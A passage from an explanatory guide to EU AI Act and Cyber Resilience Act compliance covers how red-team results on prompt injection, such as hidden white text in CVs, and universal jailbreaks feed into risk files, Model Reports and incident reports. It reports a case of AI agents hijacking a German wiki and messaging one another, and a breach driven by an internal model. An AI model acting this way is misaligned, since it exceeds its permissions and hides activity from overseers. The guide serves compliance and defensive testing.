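For a reader of the public report, the most serious omission would be the search of the live logs. Finding a flaw in testing doesn't show whether anyone exploited it, and with six months of logs, the company could support a claim that nobody had done so only for those six months.

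Most of the other gaps are reasonable. But the company could publish the assumption about attackers without helping them, and outsiders could then see how it got from a 3% success rate to a verdict of "acceptable".

### Who checks

For most stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance under the internal control procedure in Article 43. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product or its documents.

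No outside body has to read the file before launch, and Articles 9 and 15 don't require outside testers. The company chose to bring in the two people from the security firm. An authority may first open the file after a rejected applicant complains or the company reports an incident. Its powers to demand documents work much the same way for every provider. The tests could be three years old by then, which is a good reason to write them up for a reader who can't call the tester.

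Other high-risk systems face more scrutiny. The provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's own procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

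Self-assessment lets the managing director who wants to ship version 3.2 also decide whether its risks are acceptable, while the people who bear those risks have no say. But few outside assessors understand both hiring and prompt injection, and requiring their approval could delay repairs as well as launches. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to recruitment and most other listed uses, but it must take into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Incident reports and badly kept files would be the obvious evidence for such a change.

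The company has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. A new language model could easily count as one. But the company knows it will eventually replace the model, so it could describe the replacement in the first assessment, along with the attacks the new model must withstand and the maximum success rates allowed for those attacks. If the new model passed those tests, the company would have a good case that the replacement was a planned change, unless the model passed only because the company had dropped the difficult attacks.

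### Two draft standards

Articles 9 and 15 require a provider to manage risk and resist attack, but they don't specify how many CVs to test or how skilled the attacker should be. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply that detail, but the two standards most relevant to a red-team report are still drafts.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity under Article 15(5). The provider describes the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The draft has clauses on adversarial testing (including test design and what the attacker is assumed to know), red-team testing, acceptance criteria, events that trigger new tests, and documentation, including what belongs in the instructions for use.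 Red-team reports differ most on these subjects, so common rules would make the reports much easier to compare.

The draft also defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in data which an AI system later processes. That definition fits the white text in the CV, which should settle whether such attacks count. The draft's definition of a confidentiality attack fits the salary histories less well, because its examples are about extracting training data, model parameters or system prompts, and the salary histories were in an ordinary database.

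The main limit of the draft standard prEN 18282 is that it covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. RA-2026-07 combined an AI weakness (the model followed instructions in hidden text) with a conventional one (a missing permission check). A company that worked only through prEN 18282 might install a better text filter but leave the database unchanged.

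The draft's coverage is also uneven. Measures against data poisoning take up more than two pages, while the clause on threats to generative models gets about one. The clauses on red-team testing and acceptance criteria start on the same page, which leaves little room for detail. The finished standard is unlikely to contain a number such as "no more than 1% in 500 attempts", but it may still be useful if it makes providers write down their own number and defend it. According to the draft, no provider can eliminate all cybersecurity risk, and providers may use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable if they justify those measures in the technical documentation.

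CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft of prEN 18228, which supports Article 9. It borrows much of its approach from product safety and its definition of a risk management file from a medical device standard. The file includes a written test plan. The draft has separate clauses on test reporting, the order of risk controls, the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

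The medical model has a weakness when applied to hiring. A patient who accepts the risk of a device usually also gets the benefit, but the recruitment assistant saves the employer time while applicants bear the risk. The provider is therefore weighing a benefit to one group against a risk to another. The draft's informative annex on fundamental rights gives non-binding guidance on setting criteria for interference with those rights.

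The draft's definition of "state of the art" also affects how hard testers have to try. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The draft defines this as currently and generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider might use that definition to defend testing with only a fixed list of old attacks. That argument gets weaker as adaptive attacks become a routine part of developers' reports.

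### What a finished standard would change

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Authorities then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise, so the provider doesn't have to justify every choice from scratch. Without the presumption, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail how it has met the requirements by other means.

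The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. If the EU cited prEN 18282 in its present form, a provider that followed it would be presumed to conform on AI-specific weaknesses but, on a strict reading, not on the missing permission check.

As of December 2026, neither draft gives a presumption of conformity. The public enquiry on prEN 18282, in which national standards bodies collect comments, ended in Germany on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists both drafts as still under development. So far the Official Journal has cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes as a clear path to compliance with Article 17. That standard covers how a provider organises its work, and a well-organised provider can still sell an assistant that leaks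 data.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards might take. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced in October 2025 that the enquiry on EN 18286 would begin within weeks. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported the standard's publication at the end of July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its status as a harmonised standard from 14 October, nearly a year after the enquiry was due to begin. The enquiry on prEN 18282 began in May 2026, so at the same pace that standard would reach the Official Journal around April 2027, about seven months before the high-risk rules apply. This estimate rests on only one example, and a cybersecurity standard may prove more contentious than one on management.

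To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that they can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well and deal with the comments in the next edition. If they do this with prEN 18282, a gap that experts pointed out last summer could remain in the first edition, and providers could rely on that edition. The Commission is a second check, because it reviews the substance of each standard before citing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The transparency of this process is disputed. In November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

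If the standards come too late, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41, which would carry the same presumption of conformity. Until then, a small company can use the draft standards as a checklist and state which edition it followed. This is decent evidence of care, though an authority does not have to accept it.

### Two other routes for cybersecurity

One way to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 without a harmonised AI standard is through Article 42, which accepts a certificate or statement of conformity issued under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal. The system is then presumed to meet those requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. If the assessors examined the login page and the encryption but never uploaded a CV containing malicious instructions, the certificate is not evidence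 that the system resists prompt injection.

The Digital Omnibus added the second route, Article 42(3) of the AI Act. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

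Under the last condition, the small company would still have to show that the assistant resists manipulated CVs, and would need the same October and November tests to do so. It would avoid only a second set of paperwork. The first European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, but a product can meet rules written for ordinary software and still follow an instruction written in white text on a CV.

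Both routes cover only cybersecurity. The requirements on accuracy, robustness, risk management and instructions for use still apply, so a certified assistant could still breach Article 9 if nobody had estimated how a manipulated ranking affects the other applicants. The second route is also open only to products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, and it is doubtful that the Act covers an assistant that employers use entirely through a website.

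## How test results enter the Model Report on a general-purpose model

The small company can't complete its risk file with its own tests alone, because the language model inside the recruitment assistant belongs to the large developer. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, what the model can do with its safeguards off and how hard the model would be to steal. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires the developer to test the model if it is one with systemic risk. If the developer has also signed the Code, it already has to send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

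### What Article 55 and Annex XI require

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use those models. A model that helps thousands of criminals write malicious software could create such a risk.

Article 55 gives the provider four duties:

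- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents, and report them without undue delay along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

Annex XI requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, with criteria, metrics and results, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. The provider must also describe the measures it took to conduct internal or external adversarial testing. Attack results are also evaluation results, so the provider must report them even though the second requirement, taken literally, covers only how it organised its red team. The annex qualifies that requirement with "where applicable",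 but Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for these models.

The provider hands over the Annex XI documentation when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. Signatories of the Code send their Model Report without waiting for a request.

### From a test result to a release decision

Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, set out the steps from a possible danger to a decision about release:

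1. The provider identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also looks for others, such as risks to privacy, and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
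3. It compares the result with its acceptance criteria. These are usually tiers of capability, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
4. It applies a safety margin, because the model may improve after the test, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards.
5. It goes ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
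6. It explains the decision and the evidence in the Model Report.

The provider defines the tiers itself and justifies them in a document called a framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then it may have seen many of the test results, so a new provider could set the limit just above them. This would be harder for an established provider, which must record every change to its framework in a dated changelog entry and give the reason.

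OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. A model is in the middle biological tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. But harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and the Code allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside those four. The public text therefore seems to fall short of the Code, though the unredacted framework that the AI Office receives may contain more.

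A poor robustness result should change the decision when the case for release depends on the safeguards. Suppose the large developer uses the same tiers, and its new model reaches the middle biological tier. The developer plans to release it with filters and trained refusals. It expects the relevant attackers to give up after 100 hours of trying to get past these safeguards, and adds a safety margin of 200 hours. It therefore requires that skilled testers need at least 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all forbidden questions. If a tester finds one in 40 hours, the safeguards don't meet the criterion.

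Under Measure 4.2, the developer has to hold the model back or restrict access, for example to vetted laboratories. It also has to add safeguards, then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. Blocking that one jailbreak wouldn't be enough, because the next tester might find a different one just as fast.

The margin would still apply to a result of 200 hours, because the developer added it in case its estimate of 100 hours was wrong, and the test gives no reason to think the estimate has become more reliable. A manager with a launch date might be more tempted to excuse this result and call the margin excessive, since 200 hours is twice as long as the developer expects attackers to keep trying.

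The same 40-hour jailbreak wouldn't block every release. If the model couldn't help a beginner make a weapon even with its safeguards off, bypassing them wouldn't increase this particular risk. A robustness result is therefore hard to interpret without the capability result.

The developer might also argue that rival models are just as easy to jailbreak, so releasing one more changes little. Clauses that allow this argument are called "marginal risk" clauses. If developers could use them freely, the least careful one would set the standard for everyone. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

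Published figures rarely show whether a model passed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the remaining 8.5% is low enough depends on the limit OpenAI had set and on how much its other safeguards catch. These include classifiers, which are programs that look for misuse, and later investigation of suspicious activity. OpenAI's framework mentions performance levels set in advance but gives no figures, and it describes the finding that a model has reached a tier as "a holistic judgment". Some judgement is unavoidable because tests can mislead, but outsiders can't tell from this which result would have stopped the release.

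### The evidence in the report

Under Measure 7.3, the provider includes in the report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. If the large developer adds a filter and the next round of testers needs 340 hours, the report has to contain both that result and the earlier 40-hour one.

For each evaluation, the provider describes the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it brought out the model's full abilities (elicitation), for example with better tools or more computing time. It also compares the scores with human scores where possible, with those of other model versions, and across test settings. For the jailbreak test, the AI Office would need to know whether the testers understood how the filter worked, who decided that an answer was dangerous, and whether 340 hours was one person's effort or the total for a team of ten.

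The provider must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when the model's safeguards are on. This comparison shows how much the case for release depends on the safeguards. A small difference could mean that the model is harmless either way or that the safeguards barely work, so the report has to give both estimates.

The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to show what a test looked like and whether the scoring makes sense, but too few to check for rare errors. If a judging model had misgraded 30% of the answers, five samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one mistake, but if it had misgraded 3%, the chance would be 14%. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. The provider must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, which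 would cover the conversation with the 40-hour jailbreak.

The report then describes every safeguard, explains why it is robust enough, and states its limits. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. For the large developer, a more ordinary limit might be that the filter misses questions spread over several conversations, or that some approved customers get the model without the filter. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations cover such trusted access programmes less consistently than they do the standard product.

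GovAI also finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Code requires each provider to explain its method but doesn't prescribe a common one, so the AI Office could receive two complete reports and still not know which model is safer.

### Reasons for proceeding, and what would undo them

Under Measure 7.2, the provider justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explains how it reached the decision. The large developer might write:

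> With its safeguards off, the model can help a beginner make a known biological agent. We consider the risk acceptable because our testers needed 340 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and our minimum is 300 hours, which includes a safety margin of 200. This reasoning would no longer hold if someone published a universal jailbreak, if we connected the model to laboratory equipment, or if someone stole the weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. The safety committee delayed the release from September to November so that we could repeat the test. One outside evaluator considered 340 hours too few, and we explain in an annex why we disagree.

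The evaluator has a point, since a luckier tester might have needed only 60 hours. The condition about theft shows why Article 55 combines testing with cybersecurity. A developer's filters run on its own servers, so they cannot control a stolen copy.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. This is too strong for signatories of the Code, who must give reasons in the Model Report and also keep a record of key decisions and why they chose a particular method, which the AI Office can request. But the paper is right that providers still make the choices. The large developer must explain its limit of 300 hours, but the Code doesn't specify whether 300 is enough. Martino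 Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them, which would at least help outsiders compare one developer's limit with another's.

The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A condition that the report said would undermine the justification may have been met, or the model may have gained abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power. Other possible grounds are a change in how customers use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. A published attack technique can therefore require a provider to update its report on a model it hasn't changed.

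If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update to the Model Report, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed.

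OpenAI's public framework describes the six-month rule more loosely than the Code does, saying OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what it has the means to do) stay the same. If OpenAI gave an unchanged model access to a new tool, the Code would require the six-month update, but OpenAI's wording might not.

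### The Model Report beside a public system card

OpenAI records its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details of them in system cards. The two overlap, but they have different readers and rules.

| | Model Report | Typical system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Customers, researchers, the press |
| Subjects | Systemic risks | Often also everyday harms, such as risks to children |
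| Test evidence | All relevant results, with random samples | What the developer selects |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | At the developer's discretion |
| Future plans | Development and new safeguards over the next six months | No requirement |
| Updates | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Usually a new card with each major release |

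The national security exception could hide important evidence from the AI Office. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so the Office may learn little about a model's abilities in that field.

The AI Office may also receive the test evidence after the model goes on the market. The full report is due by then, but a provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days. The provider must still send an interim report straight away, with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape. The interim report needn't contain the test evidence under Measure 7.3, so the AI Office might have to accept the provider's reasons without that evidence until the full report arrives.

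Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much of that evidence a developer can publish. The card is 319 pages long, according to Digital Applied (2026). The models are now two versions old, but the card is still useful to compare with Measure 7.3.

| Measure 7.3 item | What the card shows |
|---|---|
| Results | Adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time |
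| How the provider ran the test | 200 attempts per scenario |
| Comparison between versions | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as reference points |
| Safeguards on and off | Most results for Mythos 5 without Fable's added safeguards, some for Fable 5 with them |
| Description of safeguards | Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Opus 4.8 |

The attack figures come from Digital Applied, and the two rows on safeguards come from jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the card. Anthropic itself makes the comparisons with earlier models, and says Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

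Digital Applied compares the 0.41% with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which is VentureBeat's figure for that model with additional safeguards. If Anthropic compared the two models under the same conditions, the 0.41% was also measured with additional safeguards.

Two other items can look complete when they aren't. Transcripts in a card count as random samples only if the developer drew them at random, with at least five from each relevant evaluation, so conversations picked to illustrate a point don't count. A statement of the safeguards' limits has to explain what gets past them, so a list of safeguards isn't enough.

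A card can also contain results that a Model Report may lack. Test results on prompt injection against office tools matter a great deal to the small company, but the AI Office receives them only if they help it understand a systemic risk. Developers sometimes also publish companion documents. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, links to a compliance framework and a redacted version of the August risk report.

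### Deadlines for serious incidents

Tests can't reveal every failure before release, so Article 55 also requires incident reports. The Act says to file these "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for the initial report.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
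| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed to the incident. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

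A 2026 case shows gaps in these categories. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report in September but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. TNW points out that nobody has shown measurable harm and that such behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. The five-day limit would apply if the takeover counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Even if it doesn't, it may be a near miss, which can require an update to the Model Report.

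Unreleased models are a bigger gap, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it had never released, but it did tell the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Signatories to the Code have less freedom to stay silent, because Commitment 9 covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the Code expressly includes development before release in that lifecycle. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act, so a developer that hasn't signed could still rely on the exclusion.

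### Who has signed, and what the others must show

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Many of the smaller companies on the list therefore probably don't have to write a Model Report.

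Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either. Article 55 still applies to any provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, even if the model is free to download. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

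The Act doesn't list such means. According to GovAI, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses them, so refusing to sign doesn't give a company an easier standard to meet. A company that doesn't sign is probably safest going through the Code measure by measure and explaining what it does instead. If Meta had no Model Report, for example, it would need another document that connects its test results to its decision to release.

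The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even if a signatory submits a familiar set of documents, the AI Office can still find that the tests behind them were inadequate.

### What a tool-maker can take from its provider

The small company normally won't receive the Model Report. Article 53 entitles it to some documentation, but the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results. It covers items such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, input formats and training data. The documentation must also enable the company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own obligations under the Act. A company that has to show that its hiring tool resists attack therefore has a good argument for requesting robustness results, although the developer can protect its trade secrets.

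The Code's Transparency chapter gives the developer 14 days to supply the necessary documentation, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page has a form for requesting documentation. The page also states that customers are responsible for their own compliance, so the small company can't pass its duties back to the developer by filing the developer's answer.

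The developer's results are most useful for things the small company can't check itself, such as whether someone tampered with the training data or how well the developer guards the weights. Published attack success rates also help the company choose between models, provided the test conditions are similar.

Before using any result, the small company has to find out which product the developer tested. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat site, and its system prompt contains safety instructions. The small company buys access through such an interface, so it starts from the weaker result and has to write and test its own safety instructions.

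The company building on the model also has to test everything it added, from the PDF converter to the database permissions. The large developer may have spent 340 hours testing the model on biological weapons and never tested how it ranks accountants.

In its risk file, the small company could record what it took from the developer like this:

> We rely on the developer's account of how it protects the model and its training data, and could not check that account. The developer reports that hidden instructions succeed 2% of the time within 15 attempts, in tests without CVs. We used this figure to choose the model, but estimated the risk to applicants from our own tests in October and November 2026. We have not seen the Model Report.

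The small company should also ask for a contract clause on updates. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the developer may have to revise its Model Report and tell the AI Office within five business days of approving the revision, but the Code doesn't require it to give its customers the same notice.

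## Ordinary AI products: the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law

Advance notice of changes to a model matters to any company that builds on one, even if its product isn't high-risk. Suppose the small company also sells a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension in their code editor. The assistant reads a project's files, sends parts of them through the company's server to the large developer's model, and can run commands on the programmer's computer. The AI Act doesn't require the company to test this tool against attack, but the Cyber Resilience Act will, and data protection law already does if the tool handles personal data.

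### Which AI tools count as products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that a business supplies on the EU market and that connects to a device or network. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, whether the Act covers software depends on where it runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act covers apps and browser extensions that users install, but not a web application that they only open in a browser, unless the application supports a covered product.

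Software on the maker's own servers can also be part of the product, but only if the maker developed it or is responsible for its development, and the product would lose one of its functions without it. This can be any function, not just the main one, according to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's reading of the guidance.

| Part of the coding assistant | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
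|---|---|---|
| Extension in the editor | Yes | Programmers install it and run it on their own computers |
| The company's server | Yes, as remote data processing | The company wrote the software, and the assistant can't answer without it |
| The large developer's model | Probably not as part of the product | The large developer built it for any customer |
| A separate version that runs only in a browser | No | Users install nothing |

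The entry for the model relies on an example in the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). In the example, an e-reader's maker keeps customers' books on an outside storage service that anyone can buy. The service isn't part of the product, but the maker has to treat it like a component by choosing it carefully, securing the connection and including it in the risk assessment. A language model on general sale seems comparable. But if the large developer sold its own coding assistant, the model service would probably be part of that product, because the developer would have developed both the extension and the model.

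Readers of the final guidance disagree about whether the server that delivers updates counts as remote data processing. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) excludes it, listing update distribution among the maker's internal systems, while SCHUTZWERK includes a maker's own update service. An auditor should examine the server either way, because whoever controls it can install malicious code on every customer's computer.

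The recruitment assistant runs entirely in a browser, so it falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act and can't use the shortcut in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. That would change if the company sold an add-in that let recruiters rank applicants from their e-mail program. The add-in would be a product, and the server behind it would be part of that product. Pure online services may instead fall under NIS 2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, which covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance leaves some cloud services exposed to overlapping duties under both laws.

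Open-source projects get lighter treatment only if their source code is open to everyone, not just paying customers. According to Orrick, the Act doesn't count a free open-source program as on the market unless its maker uses it to earn money in other ways, or requires users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A free coding assistant that required users to share their conversations as training data could therefore lose the exemption, since those conversations often contain personal data. People who contribute code but don't control releases have no duties under the Act. If the small company offered both a paid edition and a free open-source one, it would be the manufacturer of the first and have the lighter duties of an "open-source software steward" for the second.

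### Duties that an audit can serve

Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt from these duties until someone substantially modifies them. Even a small update can count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the maker hadn't considered, for example by letting a coding assistant take commands from a website for the first time.

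The manufacturer has to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, and its own appetite for risk can't be the standard. Orrick explains that, under the guidance, the remaining risk must be acceptable for the product's intended and foreseeable use, regardless of the manufacturer's commercial strategy or costs. If no available measure achieves this, the manufacturer may have to change the design or drop a function. A warning to customers is rarely enough. For example, SCHUTZWERK says that a note to "operate in trusted networks only" doesn't replace a login. By the same reasoning, telling programmers to open only projects they trust doesn't replace asking for their approval before the assistant runs a command.

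Audit results can show whether protective measures work. SCHUTZWERK recommends a register that links each threat to a measure, evidence that the measure works, and the decision on the remaining risk. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the technical documentation, which includes the risk assessment, so the register should make sense to someone outside the company.

A product must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the March draft, a manufacturer can know of a vulnerability through its own testing, so an audit finding can delay a launch even if nobody outside the company has heard of it. The rule depends on the risk assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs how severe and how exploitable the flaw is. Without that assessment, the rule might ban every tool built on a language model, because every maker knows that hidden instructions sometimes work.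 The small company could probably defend a launch if 1% of hidden instructions changed the style of the assistant's comments, but it would struggle to do so if 1% made the assistant run commands.

The manufacturer must keep testing after launch, throughout a support period of at least five years, unless customers are expected to use the product for less time. Orrick notes that the manufacturer must also review whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same tests at intervals isn't enough. This is important for AI tools because several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had performed almost perfectly against fixed attacks. The small company can run a fixed set of attacks each month to detect changes, but it must add new techniques as they appear.

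If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Under the March draft, this duty covers flaws in the component itself, but not flaws in how the company combined it with its own code. Prompt injection usually involves both kinds of flaw, because the model follows the hidden text and the company has given it permission to act. It is also uncertain whether an online model counts as a component for this purpose. The company should tell the large developer anyway, since the draft encourages makers to pass on such observations and only the large developer can retrain the model.

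Manufacturers also need a single contact point for reports of flaws and a coordinated disclosure policy that they enforce, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). The small company wrote such a policy voluntarily for the recruitment assistant, but it will be required to have one for the coding assistant. For ordinary products, which probably include the coding assistant, the manufacturer checks its own compliance and signs the declaration without needing an outside auditor's approval.

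### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty also covers products that were on the market before that date and products whose support period has ended. Manufacturers needn't report exploitation they knew about before 11 September. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jones Day (2026).

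Suppose that on the morning of Monday 16 November a customer tells the small company that the coding assistant has contacted an unknown server. By 15:00 the company is reasonably certain that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in the assistant.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Tuesday 17 November, 15:00 |
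| Notification with an initial assessment | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Thursday 19 November, 15:00 |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification | Depends on the category |

A temporary measure can start the 14-day period for the final report. If the company tells customers on 17 November how to switch off the assistant's ability to run commands, and that counts as a mitigating measure, the report is due by 1 December. The permanent fix may not be ready by then, so the company should state in the report what remains to be done.

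The manufacturer files each report once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer selects the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) responsible for it, normally in the country where it makes most decisions about its products' cybersecurity. If it picks the wrong one, it may have to file again. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time, and the CSIRT forwards the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the CSIRT can delay forwarding it for security reasons.

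The early warning can be short. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, it must at least name the member states where the manufacturer knows the product is available. For a severe incident, it must also indicate whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act. This first report is therefore not meant to wait until the company understands the attack.

The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment that it must carry out immediately. But the platform doesn't record that moment, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out. The small company should therefore write down when the customer's message arrived, who examined it and when they reached their conclusion. Without that record, an authority may suspect that the assessment took longer than the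 company says.

The company must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it doesn't inform them in time, the CSIRT can. If publishing technical details would help attackers, the March draft allows manufacturers to give them only to the customers concerned.

### Found by testers or used by attackers

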